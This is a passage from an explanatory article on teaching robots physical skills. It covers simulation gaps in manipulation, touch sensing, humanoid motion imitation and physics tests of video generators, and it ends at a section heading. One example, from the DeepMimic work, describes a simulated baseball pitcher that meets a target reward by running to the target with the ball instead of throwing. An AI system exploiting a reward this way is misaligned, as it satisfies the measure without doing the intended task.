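Most of those details are manageable for a drone. It touches only air, and its mass and motors are nearly the same on every flight, so engineers can measure them once. Drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing. A walking robot touches the ground only briefly, with its own well-measured feet, and can make up for a slip on the next step. Humanoids learn whole-body motion in simulation for similar reasons. Manipulation is harder because the object is different each time and contact is the task itself.

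Contact is also where simulators take their biggest shortcuts. To save computing time, they often reduce the area where two surfaces meet to a few points, simplify the friction condition and treat materials as springs. They also calculate motion in steps. The simulations in *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) use steps of 5 ms, and a finger moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 2.5 mm in that time. It can therefore go from not touching the glass to being well inside it in a single step, and the simulator then has to apply a plausible but artificial force to push it out. Goldberg adds that friction changes with microscopic variations in the surface, which are extremely hard to measure, let alone model.

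### Training in many versions of physics

Since nobody can find the right friction coefficient for every glass, engineers often train with many wrong ones. This is domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated attempt, a program draws a new set of physical values $\xi$ from a chosen distribution $p$, and training looks for the policy with the best average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right].$$

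*Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), which trains a robot hand to turn an object to a requested position, uses a typical set of ranges. The mass varies from 10 to 100 grams, friction from half to twice its normal value, and the centre of mass by up to 5 mm in each direction. The policy also receives an estimate of the object's position that is up to 150 ms old and typically 10 mm off in each direction, and in 3% of steps it receives no new estimate.

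Halving the dry glass's friction coefficient lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3. If a policy is trained on both values and cannot tell them apart, it will learn to press with at least 4.9 N every time. Randomisation therefore makes a policy robust, but sometimes makes it press harder than necessary. A policy that remembers the last few moments can do better, because it can work out from a small slip which glass it is holding.

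The method can fail when real values lie outside the simulated ranges. *D-REX* (2026) describes a grasping policy that was trained on masses between 0.5 and 1.5 kg and succeeded 89% of the time in simulation, but did worse on much lighter real objects. *D-REX* instead estimates the mass of the particular object and gives it to the policy. *ConCent* (2026) identifies a more fundamental limit, that varying the values doesn't help much when the simulated contact has the wrong structure. For example, changing the friction of a bolt simulated as a smooth cylinder won't give it a thread.

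### What simulation has achieved for manipulation

Recent results range from no gap to a very large one. *A Balanced Data Diet* is a good test because it used one method to train policies for three assembly tasks. A teacher policy with access to exact positions first learned each task in simulation. A second policy, which received only camera images, then learned to copy the teacher with DAgger. This camera policy ran on a real robot arm without any real training data.

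The robot put a gear on its shaft almost as reliably as in simulation. With a nut that had to turn about six and a half times on a bolt, success fell from 89% in simulation to 37.5% on the real robot, which succeeded only about once every four minutes. Many successes came from trying again. On the rod-in-hole task, 29% of attempts worked at the first insertion and 61% in the end. According to the paper, the simulated gripper had a friction coefficient of 100, at which almost any squeeze holds an object. At that value, our glass would need 0.015 N per finger.

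Better randomisation can shrink the gap between simulation and reality. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a robot hand with 16 joints learned six tasks in simulation, using randomisation ranges that were either tuned by hand or chosen with help from an AI model. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) found that a flexible, tentacle-like arm moved by cables scored slightly higher in reality than in simulation, though they come from only 21 and 23 trials.

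| Task | In simulation | On the real robot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a gear on a shaft | 96% | 94% | *A Balanced Data Diet* |
| Rod into a hole | 93% | 61% | *A Balanced Data Diet* |
| Nut onto a bolt | 89% | 37.5% | *A Balanced Data Diet* |
| Pick and place, hand-tuned ranges | 93% | 72% | *DexSim2Real* |
| Pick and place, model-guided ranges | 97% | 92% | *DexSim2Real* |
| Turning a cube in the hand, hand-tuned ranges | 65% | 32% | *DexSim2Real* |
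| Turning a cube in the hand, model-guided ranges | 81% | 71% | *DexSim2Real* |
| Flexible arm, grasping | 73% | 76% | *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* |
| Flexible arm, pressing a switch | 73% | 78% | *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* |

The gap between simulated and real performance is more closely related to how much precise, sustained contact a task requires than to how difficult the task is overall. The flexible arm is far from perfect, but it fails about equally often in simulation and in reality. Its designers attribute the failures to the demonstrations and the policy rather than the simulated physics. The arm's flexibility probably helps too, for the same reason that a soft fingertip does.

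Some engineers now simulate only the parts of a task that they trust a simulator to get right. *SARI* (2026) combines simulated approaches to an object with real recordings of the contact. When the object was in a position the real recordings had not covered, success ranged from 81% with a book to 25% with a drawer. In *TDC* (2026), a policy trained in simulation chooses the direction in which the arm should yield, and a person sets how strongly it should yield.

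Success in simulation can therefore be a poor guide to success in reality. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested robot systems built on video models in simulation and on real robots, and found only a weak association between simulated and real performance, although each real condition had just 10 to 20 trials.

### Brooks's argument

If simulators and cameras both miss the forces, a robot could measure them directly, as people do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, built a whole case on this in September 2025. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argues as follows:

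1. Human dexterity relies on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons sense force as well.
2. Learning from large datasets succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already worked out how to record those signals and prepare them in a form that kept what mattered.
3. Nobody has done this for touch. We have no established way to record it, store it or play it back.
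4. Humanoid companies train mainly on video of people's hands. Brooks names Figure and Tesla, both of which had recently announced a turn to such video.
5. More video therefore will not make their robots dexterous.

Brooks also suspects that the robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Most policies map sensor readings to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest here, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and he recalls investors asking why it didn't build humanoids. Investors, however, valued Figure at $39 billion in a funding round that same month, according to *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

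Brooks's most vivid evidence for the first premise is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. When a reader asked whether slow robots might still be useful, Brooks answered that speed wasn't his point and that current approaches could not learn the tasks at all. The videos don't support that stronger claim, because the woman still lights a match with numb fingertips.

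Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she could not do everything that factory work or nursing demands, and gave the example of finding one object among several in a bag by feel. His reply is fair, because the companies he criticises promise robots that can do any manual job.

### Robots that manage without touch

Robots using only cameras have done more delicate work than Brooks expected. To show how far robots had to go, he pointed to his colleague Benjie Holson's household challenges. Physical Intelligence's robots soon completed most of them, using policies that take in no touch readings. Zheng and colleagues' robot hands separated single cards and worked a syringe after training mostly on video of people, an approach close to the one Brooks rejects. Both groups also used some recordings from robots, and neither group's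 robots came near human reliability.

A camera often shows the effects of force. Cloth wrinkles when a gripper pulls it, and a soft finger visibly bends. The robot's joints also give it a crude sense of touch, because fingers that stop short of where the computer sent them have probably touched something. Brooks, responding to a similar suggestion, said that some of the sensing has to be in the skin, at the point of contact.

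More video could make up for missing touch only where the missing quantity leaves some trace in the picture. A third reader objected that sceptics once raised the same doubt about language, yet models learned to write without ever seeing the things that words refer to. But the two cans in Zorin and colleagues' test look identical until the robot lifts them, so more footage of identical cans would not help.

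### What touch sensors add

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) at the Toyota Research Institute measured what touch adds in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They fixed two thin pressure pads, each with 32 by 16 sensing points, inside a robot's gripper. They trained policies with and without the pads' readings, using about 200 successful demonstrations per task, and ran 1,000 real trials. For three of the tasks they also removed the camera on the robot's wrist, leaving one camera that viewed the scene and another with a view like a person's.

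| Task | Two cameras | With touch added | With wrist camera added | With both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
| Putting a plug in a socket | 15% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 47% | 65% |

The bag, which is almost exactly Brooks's example, produced the largest gain. Touch helped the whiteboard robot mainly by letting it pick up the eraser, which it did in 48 of 60 attempts with the pads and 23 of 60 without. Touch made no difference in placing a rigid block, where a camera shows nearly everything that matters, and both policies succeeded 60% of the time. The team could not explain why two of the policies with touch did slightly worse once they had a wrist camera. These results come from one robot and one training run per condition.

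Touch helps less when the task is easier or the sensor is worse. Averaged over the six sensors that Zorin and colleagues tried, touch raised success with the light and heavy cans from 69% to 78%. The most expensive sensor, at $965, made the result worse. Covering the fingers with a grippier, softer material raised camera-only success from 62.5% to 81%. Friction was a drawback when the robot had to rotate a container on a table, because the container needed to slip a little.

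Those policies ran at 20 steps a second and performed 32 steps before reading their sensors again, so they could not respond to anything they touched for 1.6 seconds at a time. A slipping glass would fall from the robot's grip well before then. The study therefore tests how touch helps a robot identify an object, and probably understates how much it helps a robot catch one that is slipping.

Much also depends on how the policy uses touch readings. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), appending touch data to the model's other inputs raised average success on four tasks from 58.75% to 68.75%. Letting the touch and vision parts of the network exchange information in both directions, and training it to predict the next touch readings, raised average success to 95%. Jin and colleagues added touch to a policy built on a video model, and its success on a real robot rose from 17.5% to 37.5%. Even with touch,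 the policy picked up a chip in only 45% of attempts, up from 15%.

#### Learning with touch, working without it

The woman with numb fingertips had a lifetime of experience handling things with fingers that could feel. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a robot something comparable. They trained a teacher policy on camera images and touch readings, then a student policy that received only the images. At each training step, both policies received the same partly refined sequence of actions, and the student learned to match the teacher's next refinement and some of its internal calculations. The student also trained on the original demonstrations, 50 for each task.

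On four real tasks, an ordinary camera-only policy succeeded 50% of the time, the teacher with working touch sensors 76.25%, and the student with no touch sensors 72.5%. When inserting a USB plug, the student and teacher each succeeded only 25% of the time, against 5% for the ordinary policy. The method fell short on sorting balls, where the student succeeded 80% of the time and the teacher 100%. *UniTacVLA* (2026) also found that touch data in training helps even when the robot has none while working.

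This supports Brooks's view that video leaves out information that matters for dexterity, since the same demonstrations produced a better policy once they included touch. But it weakens the idea that a dexterous robot needs anything like 17,000 receptors. Touch may matter most for whoever collects the data, and the robot may need it only for information that images cannot provide.

#### How much touch data exists

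Brooks's third premise holds up well. Zorin and colleagues compared touch sensors ranging from a pad that outputs one number to a tiny camera that films a soft membrane from behind. These sensors have no common data format like the pixel. Touch datasets are also very small. *TacMind* (2026) introduces a touch model pretrained on about 40 hours of real and simulated demonstrations, whereas NVIDIA has a million hours of tracked human video. Brooks praises an MIT attempt to collect better data, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it and feels the forces on the robot's joints.

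The shortage may matter less than he thinks, because a robot can learn most of what it needs from images and add touch at the end of training. *SimpleTouch* (2026) added touch to a model trained without it, using 50 demonstrations per task, and averaged 77.5% on six tasks. A rival model pretrained on large amounts of touch data scored 10.8 points lower. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a robot handling thousands of different objects.

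### The hands themselves

Even a policy trained on perfect data would have to run on existing hands. The usual robot hand is still two parallel jaws that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks writes that the German company Schunk sells more than a thousand versions of it, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Research hands are much more capable. The robot in *T-Rex* (2026) has two hands with 22 movable joints each and senses force and deformation at every finger. In *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026), a single grasping policy ran on three different hands and succeeded 88%, 86% and 72% of the time on ten objects. It picked up a wine glass in 14 of 15 attempts. Since the policy was the same, the 16-point spread comes from the hands and how well the policy suits them.

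Motors also add errors. Aljalbout and colleagues list delays, play in the gears, wear, and batteries whose voltage drops under load. One degree of play at the base of an 8 cm finger moves the fingertip by 1.4 mm. On the stiff hand at the start of this section, that changes the force by 7 N, more than the entire grip force on the wet glass.

Touch sensors have similar problems. When Zorin and colleagues pressed on several, a $27 contact microphone responded within about 40 ms. A pad of the type the Toyota team used took 170 ms to get close to its full reading, and a liquid-metal sensor took more than a second. The wet glass would slide almost 6 cm in 170 ms. The resting signal of some pads also drifted over an hour of use.

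Folding a towel has few of these requirements. Holson, quoted by Brooks, explains that it needs little force at the wrist, that simple pinching is enough, and that a camera can show whether the grasp worked. From watching videos, he guessed that such robots were precise to between 1 and 3 cm, which is fine for laundry but too coarse for plugging into an electrical socket, whose holes are a few millimetres wide.

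## Animation: motion that looks right and motion a body can perform

An error of two or three centimetres can stop a robot from plugging in a lamp, but it hardly shows in a dance. Humanoid robots now dance, run and play football, and they learn much of this from motion capture, the recordings of human movement that studios use to animate film and game characters. Like the videos of people folding towels, motion capture contains no motor commands, yet it transfers to robots very well. Any explanation of why robots lag behind image generators also has to account for this success.

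### Positions and forces

Kinematics describes how a body moves, such as where the knee is in each frame and how fast it is moving. Dynamics describes the forces that produce the motion. An animated figure needs only kinematics. Its file lists the angle of every joint in every frame, and the computer draws those poses whether or not a real body could reach them.

A robot has to produce each pose with forces, and it has no motor that moves its whole body through the room. Let $m$ be its mass, $\mathbf{a}$ the acceleration of its centre of mass, $\mathbf{g}$ the pull of gravity and $\mathbf{F}$ the force from the ground. Then

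$$m\,\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{F}+m\,\mathbf{g}.$$

The motors can change $\mathbf{F}$ only by pressing the feet or another part of the body against something. Feet can push on a floor but not pull on it, and friction limits how hard they can push sideways.

In the air, $\mathbf{F}$ is zero, so the time a body spends off the ground determines how high it rises. A jump that lasts $T$ seconds and ends in the posture it started from reaches a height of $gT^2/8$, which is 31 cm for half a second. If an animator stretches the same jump to a full second for effect, the body would have to rise 1.2 metres for the motion to be physically possible.

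To stand still, a robot must keep its centre of mass above the area its feet cover. If a 35 kg robot copies a pose that puts its centre of mass 10 cm past its toes, gravity tips it forward with a torque of $35\times 9.81\times 0.1\approx 34$ newton metres. Stronger ankles would not help, because the foot would roll over its toes. The robot cannot hold this pose, though it can pass through it during a step.

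### A dancer's motion on a robot's body

A good recording of a dancer shows physically possible motion because a real person performed it, but the same motion may be impossible for another body. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) lists differences between people and humanoid robots in bone length, range of movement, body shape and distribution of mass. If a program simply copies the dancer's joint angles, the robot's feet tend to float, sink into the floor or slide in the resulting motion. Roboticists therefore first adapt the motion to the robot's body, a step called retargeting.

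Sliding feet can come from a small mistake in scaling. Suppose a program multiplies the distance between pelvis and foot by $s_{\text{foot}}$, to fit the robot's shorter legs, and the pelvis's travel across the floor by $s_{\text{root}}$. If $p$ stands for the dancer's recorded positions, the robot's foot goes to

$$s_{\text{foot}}\,(p_{\text{foot}}-p_{\text{root}})+s_{\text{root}}\,p_{\text{root}}.$$

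While the dancer's foot is planted and the pelvis moves forward by $d$, the robot's foot moves by $(s_{\text{root}}-s_{\text{foot}})\,d$, where $s_{\text{root}}$ scales the pelvis's travel and $s_{\text{foot}}$ scales the foot's position relative to the pelvis. If the legs are scaled to 0.75, the travel is left at 1 and $d=70$ cm, the robot's foot slides 17.5 cm when it should stay still.

A planted foot that slides across the floor looks slightly wrong on a screen, but a robot needs that foot to push its body along. *Movens-Zero* (2026), which collects humanoid training data from videos of people, flags clips as bad if the body accelerates horizontally while both feet are moving fast over the floor, because the feet cannot be supplying the push.

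To measure how errors in adapting recorded motions affect a robot's performance, Araújo and colleagues adapted 21 motions to the Unitree G1, a humanoid common in research, using four retargeting methods. They trained a separate policy on each result and tested the policies in simulation. Fourteen of the motions worked almost every time with all four methods, so a policy can often correct a flawed recording. Results for the other seven varied widely. Two dances of about two minutes each failed in all 100 attempts after one method had sunk the robot into the floor, by 60 cm in one case. With the other three methods, the same dances succeeded 99–100% of the time. Another method passed the legs through each other in a stop-and-go run, which succeeded 20% of the time. The team's own method, GMR, made the waist jump suddenly in one dance, and success fell to 51% in a second simulator.

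Retargeting has improved since, but it still leaves errors. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) uses a neural network to retarget motion and reports 54% fewer self-collisions than GMR, with a joint-limit violation rate of 16.8%. According to *METATRON* (2026), matching positions alone can also push a robot's body into a chair or distort its posture to avoid one.

### Finding the forces

Retargeting gives the robot a plausible series of poses, but not the forces that would produce them. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, found those forces by letting an animated character practise in a physics simulator. Thirty times a second, a policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns the difference between target and actual angle into a torque. The policy then receives a reward for resembling the recording at that moment:

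$$r=0.65\,r_{\text{pose}}+0.10\,r_{\text{velocity}}+0.15\,r_{\text{hands, feet}}+0.10\,r_{\text{centre of mass}}.$$

Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The term for hands and feet is $\exp(-40\sum d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between each hand or foot and its recorded position. If only one foot is off, the term is 0.996 at 1 cm, 0.67 at 10 cm and 0.20 at 20 cm.

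During training, an attempt ends as soon as the character's head or torso touches the floor, because otherwise some characters learn to fall over and imitate the motion lying down. Attempts also begin at random points in the recording, so the character practises landing a backflip before it has mastered the take-off. Without the random starts, it learned only a small backwards hop.

Peng and colleagues trained 24 humanoid skills this way, from clips of a few seconds each. Learning the backflip took 72 million steps, or about 28 days of simulated practice.

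The recordings transferred to a new body better than the policies did, because each body needs different forces to make the same motion. The team copied the joint angles to a simulated Atlas robot, which weighed almost four times as much as the original character. The character's own running policy scored 0.013 out of 1 on that body, while a new policy trained on the same clip scored 0.846.

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, brought the method to a real G1. Their procedure runs as follows:

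1. A program takes the retargeted motion and expresses the limbs' positions relative to the robot's torso or pelvis, so that the robot can drift a little across the floor without spoiling its posture.
2. The simulated robot earns rewards much like those in *DeepMimic*. It loses points for straining its joint limits, for jerky commands and for hitting itself.
3. An attempt ends if the torso tilts too far or a hand or foot strays too far from its recorded height. New attempts start more often at the seconds where the robot has been failing.
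4. The simulator varies three things, which are the friction of the floor, the calibration of the joints and the torso's centre of mass. It also shoves the robot at random.
5. The finished policy goes through a different simulator and then runs on the real robot.

The robot needed the extra practice on hard passages to learn long recordings. It learned three of them in 8,000 to 10,000 rounds of training with the extra practice, but without it the robot still failed on the same three after 30,000 rounds, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance.

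Delay hardly matters here because the policy uses joint sensor readings and the planned motion instead of camera images, and it runs in less than a millisecond on the robot's ordinary processor.

### From one clip to a million

Liao and colleagues chose 25 recordings, most of them several minutes long, and their policies completed all of them in simulation. They then tried 29 demanding clips on a real robot, including two cartwheels in a row, sprints, a moonwalk and a jump with a full spin. The robot still failed at times, mostly when it lost track of its own position, for example while getting up from the floor.

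Each of those policies could follow only the recording it had practised. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy on 700 hours of motion capture, using 128 graphics processors for a week. In simulation, the policy completed 99.6% of 7,016 clips of unfamiliar movements. On a real G1 it completed 123 of 124 motions, and the robot's limbs were on average 25.7 mm from their target positions relative to the body, compared with 22.3 mm for the same motions in simulation. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) likewise reports that a real G1 was about as accurate as in simulation when following four dances it had never practised.

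*SONIC* also lets a robot imitate animation that another AI model has just made. A user can type "dance like a monkey" or play some music, and the robot immediately imitates the moving figure that the model generates. The robot can use this animation directly, although the model generates body poses, which are much easier to use than pixels.

*HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) describes a policy trained on 1.3 million clips, or 2,971 hours. The policy completed 99.27% of 129,561 simulated motions with an average error of about 20 mm. That score somewhat overstates its ability, because the training data included motions from the same collection. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from 153 hours of new recordings by dance teachers, tennis coaches and other performers. The motions are sorted into four families, and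 the table gives the share that each policy completed.

| Policy | Daily movement | Fast and acrobatic | Interaction | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SONIC* | 93.8% | 82.1% | 97.6% | 20.1% |
| *Humanoid-GPT* | 94.4% | 86.9% | 97.2% | 32.9% |
| *HoloMotion-2* | 93.2% | 88.4% | 96.8% | 28.7% |

Liu, Ma and colleagues leave *Humanoid-GPT* out of their comparison because its test software receives the exact error in the pelvis's position, information a real robot would not have.

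The interaction column covers the movements of people handling objects, but the robot only has to copy those movements with nothing in its hands. The standard for passing is also lenient. An attempt fails if the pelvis, a wrist or an ankle is more than 25 cm too high or too low, or if the pelvis turns more than about 57 degrees from its target, but sideways errors do not count.

A low average error can also hide bad motion. Liu, Qi and colleagues asked six doctoral researchers in robotics to compare pairs of simulated performances, then trained a network to predict their preferences on a scale from 0 to 100. For daily movement, *Humanoid-GPT* had less than half the joint error of *SONIC*, but its score was only slightly higher, at 54.7 against 49.5. People notice when a foot slides along the ground, but the sliding barely changes an average over 29 joints.

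More recordings no longer help much. Liu, Ma and colleagues found that a smaller version of their policy averaged roughly 73–74% across the four families with 300 or 600 hours of motion, and 74.7% with nearly 3,000. Practice through reinforcement learning helped much more, raising their full policy's average from 48.9% to 76.8% after it had imitated an expert policy and learned from its corrections.

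### Football

Football adds a ball, and sometimes an opponent, to the problem of staying upright. A robot can still learn a single kick the way it learns a dance. Tech Times' *Boston Dynamics Atlas Nails Ghost Rabona for World Cup* (2026) describes how Boston Dynamics' Atlas learned a rabona, a kick in which the kicking leg swings behind the standing one. It used motion capture, retargeting and a day of computing in place of a year of practice. Atlas performed the kick on a real pitch for a Hyundai advertising campaign.

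A robot also needs perception to shoot a ball that could be anywhere. In *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a G1 first copied human kicks and then learned to aim them using cameras and laser scanning. The team also had to adjust the simulated ball until it behaved like the real one. The earlier *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a miniature humanoid that learned to play simplified one-against-one matches, block shots and get up after a fall.

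The most ambitious attempt is described in Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026). The robot model played simulated matches against recent versions of itself for more than 140 years of simulated time, with scoring as its only objective. It learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, and then played on a real humanoid. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the model had already learned to dribble and kick in separate drills before these matches, each with a human example to copy. Skild AI's announcement includes videos but no match results, and the company has not yet published how it transferred the policy to the robot. The company also considers existing robot football competitions far below human level.

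The 140 simulated years are more than the 114 years of human video in NVIDIA's largest collection, and the simulator recorded the joint commands for every moment, so recorded actions are no longer scarce for this kind of skill.

### Why the missing forces were easy to find

A good simulator calculates how the world responds to each action, which a video does not record. A simulated robot can then try millions of actions until some reproduce the recorded motion. Motion capture therefore transfers to robots, while ordinary video often does not, because the simulator gives researchers a reliable way to fill in the forces.

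As with walking robots, the simulator is reliable because it mostly has to model the robot's own rigid parts and a firm floor. Where contact matters more, accuracy drops. On the real robot, *SONIC*'s upper-body error was almost the same as in simulation (22.2 mm against 21.8 mm), but its foot error rose from 29.0 to 53.7 mm. The low scores for kneeling, rolling and getting up fit the same pattern. Liu, Qi and colleagues point out that these motions involve several contacts at once and depend on the exact shape and friction of the contact. Still, Liao and colleagues' G1 did get up from a real floor, using a policy trained on a single recording of that motion.

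A known target also helps. At every instant of a dance, the program can compare the robot with the recording and compute a reward, so nobody has to judge the result. Small errors are also acceptable. A hand that is 3 cm too low doesn't spoil the dance, and ending up 10 cm to the left usually doesn't matter.

### The same robot at the dishwasher

Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025) observes that robots perform acrobatics and dances in free space, but must fit each movement to a particular structure when climbing stairs. It calls this a classic case of Moravec's paradox, since hardly any humanoid could climb every kind of staircase at the time. Loading a dishwasher requires a much closer fit than climbing stairs.

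A robot loading plates into a rack can't use a recording as its target, because the right movement depends on which plate comes next and which slots are free. Copying a movement exactly also doesn't ensure that an object ends up in the right place. When Peng and colleagues trained a simulated baseball pitcher only to imitate a pitch, it hit a randomly placed target 5% of the time. With an added reward for hitting the target, it succeeded 75% of the time. With that reward alone, it succeeded 93% of the time, but it did so by running to the target with the ball.

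The robot also drifts from its intended position. The 20 mm error of *HoloMotion-2* does not include errors in where the robot stands on the floor. Relative to the room, the average error was 105 mm, because the robot had no outside reference to correct its drift. In a rack with slots 2.5 cm apart, that is about four slots. Cameras can correct the drift, but the robot then needs a policy that connects what it sees with how it should move, and motion capture does not provide that connection.

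Good motion tracking also doesn't guarantee that a robot can hold a plate steady. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, compared common training choices on the G1 and found that some mainly affect how well the robot handles physical interaction and have little effect on how closely it follows a motion. Simulators are also less reliable for wet plates and full racks than for feet on a floor. Engineers are working on this, and Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, describes researchers turning from walking and hopping to gears and cable connectors.

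Liu, Ma and colleagues tried the tasks closest to loading a dishwasher. They added a second model that uses the robot's own sensors to decide where the body should go, and that model directs the same controller the robot uses to box and dodge. People steered the robot through 700 demonstrations to teach it to open a refrigerator, take out a bottle of water and step back. It then succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. Carrying clothes to someone took 1,300 demonstrations and worked in 17 of 20 trials.

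## Does a realistic video contain the physics a robot needs?

A simulator can calculate the forces involved when a robot dances, but it is less reliable for handling wet plates and towels, so a video generator is an appealing replacement. The generator has trained on far more footage of people handling things than any robot company could record, and its clips look realistic. If it has also learned how objects respond to pushing and gripping, a robot could use it to preview each movement.

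### Realism, physical law and the effect of an action

People who say that a generator "understands physics" may mean that its clips look like real footage, that the motion in them obeys the laws of physics, or that it can predict what a particular action will cause. A generator can do one of these things without doing the others.

Suppose a robot's open gripper is above a towel, 2 cm to the left of the hem, and its next command is to move straight down and close. The fingers would miss the towel. Now someone gives the camera picture to a video generator with the text "the robot picks up the towel by the hem". In the clip, the gripper drifts 2 cm to the right on its way down, closes on the hem and lifts it. The lighting and the sag of the cloth look right, and the motion breaks no physical law, because a robot could have moved that way. But the clip doesn't show what the command would do,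 so a robot that relied on it would fail to pick up the towel.

The generator produced a likely future for a picture $o_t$ and a sentence $l$, a sample from $p(\text{video}\mid o_t,l)$. The robot needed a sample from $p(\text{video}\mid o_t,a_{t+1:t+k})$, the future that follows from one particular sequence of actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model in this second way, as a function from the current state and an action to the distribution of next states. Of the 163 systems it reviews, only six let a program look up the state of individual objects or physical quantities such as mass while the system runs.

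A text prompt also makes it harder to tell what a generator has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if the prompt mentions a falling apple, the generator may show it falling because the prompt says so or because it predicted the fall from the scene. A fair test of action prediction gives the generator one starting picture and several different actions, then compares each clip with what really happens after that action.

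### Tests of physical law

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulations of simple motion whose laws were known exactly. The models did well on cases like those in their training data but failed outside that range, where they tended to copy the most similar training example. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, a test in which a generator receives the start of a real recording, such as one of a liquid or a falling object, and has to continue it. They concluded that a model might acquire some physical principles from watching alone, but that large problems remained.

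Comparing a clip with one real recording has a drawback, because several different continuations may be physically possible. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by putting two objects in the same scene and checking a relation that must hold between them. In one test, two blocks of different mass slide down opposite sides of a tent-shaped ramp. Both sides have the same angle $\theta$ and coefficient of friction $\mu$, so each block accelerates at

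$$a=g(\sin\theta-\mu\cos\theta),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Mass does not appear in the formula. With a 30-degree slope and $\mu=0.3$, any block takes 0.92 seconds to slide one metre, so the two must arrive together. A generated clip of one sliding block looks fine, and only the pair reveals the error.

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are two measurements that ought to be equal, such as the arrival times, the clip's score is

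$$S=1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}.$$

A clip in which the two blocks arrive after 1 and 1.5 seconds scores 0.8. A clip in which one block takes three times as long as the other still scores 0.5.

The team tested six generators on 529 scenes covering eight phenomena. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard measure of visual quality. On the physics tests, the open model Wan 2.2 had the highest average, 0.42, followed by Google's Gemini Omni Flash with 0.41 and Veo 3.1 with 0.38. Scores varied widely between tests. Omni scored 0.85 on the two blocks, so it has learned something about sliding. In the momentum tests, balls hit blocks, and the score is the share of clips in which the correct block travels further. No model scored above 0.07. Guessing would do much better, so most clips probably contained no usable collision.

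Chen, Li and colleagues published the broadest test, *PVBench*, in October 2026. They wrote 600 prompts, about a third of them involving robots, and used specialised vision programs to measure the position, size, speed and rotation of objects in the resulting clips. Another program checked these measurements against physical laws. The table compares Wan 2.1, an open model from 2025, with ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, the best overall of the six models tested. Both generated clips from text alone, and scores run from 0 to 100.

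| What the test measures | Wan 2.1 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 64.8 | 92.2 |
| Sensible behaviour and causes | 43.7 | 83.3 |
| Picture quality and smoothness | 63.4 | 68.4 |
| Shapes and positions in space | 50.6 | 52.2 |
| Materials, light and heat | 16.4 | 47.2 |
| Movement and permanence of objects | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Forces, momentum and energy | 24.8 | 30.0 |

The newer model is much better at showing what the prompt describes and at making materials behave realistically, but barely better at geometry and mechanics. No model scored above 30 on forces, momentum and energy, with or without a starting image. Supplying an image did not consistently help, which matters because a robot would always start from a camera image. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues had no real recording to compare with for most measurements. The two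 models also come from different companies, so the table is only a rough guide to a year's progress.

Other evidence suggests that progress has been larger. Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, gave the Physics-IQ prompts to newer generators and had an AI model answer yes-or-no questions about each clip, such as whether a pillow dents when a ball lands on it. Clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 passed 69% of the physics questions, Veo 3's 68% and Wan 2.1's 46%. The researchers describe recent models as markedly better than those in the original Physics-IQ paper. But the AI model that judged the clips matched people's answers on only about 65% of the physics questions, so the percentages are approximate.

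Video generators have become better since 2024 at making ordinary events look plausible, but they are still weak at depicting collisions and forces. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes generators as capturing statistical regularities, such as objects generally falling downwards, without enforcing the physical laws behind them.

A video generator could score high on these tests and still lack the physics a robot needs. In the ramp test, a clip scores 1 if both blocks arrive together, whether they take one second or three, so a generator could pass with the friction badly wrong. The robot holding a wet glass has to know whether the coefficient of friction is 0.3 or 0.6, and it can't get that number from a relation between two objects in a picture.

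### Tests of usefulness for action

#### Previewing an action before taking it

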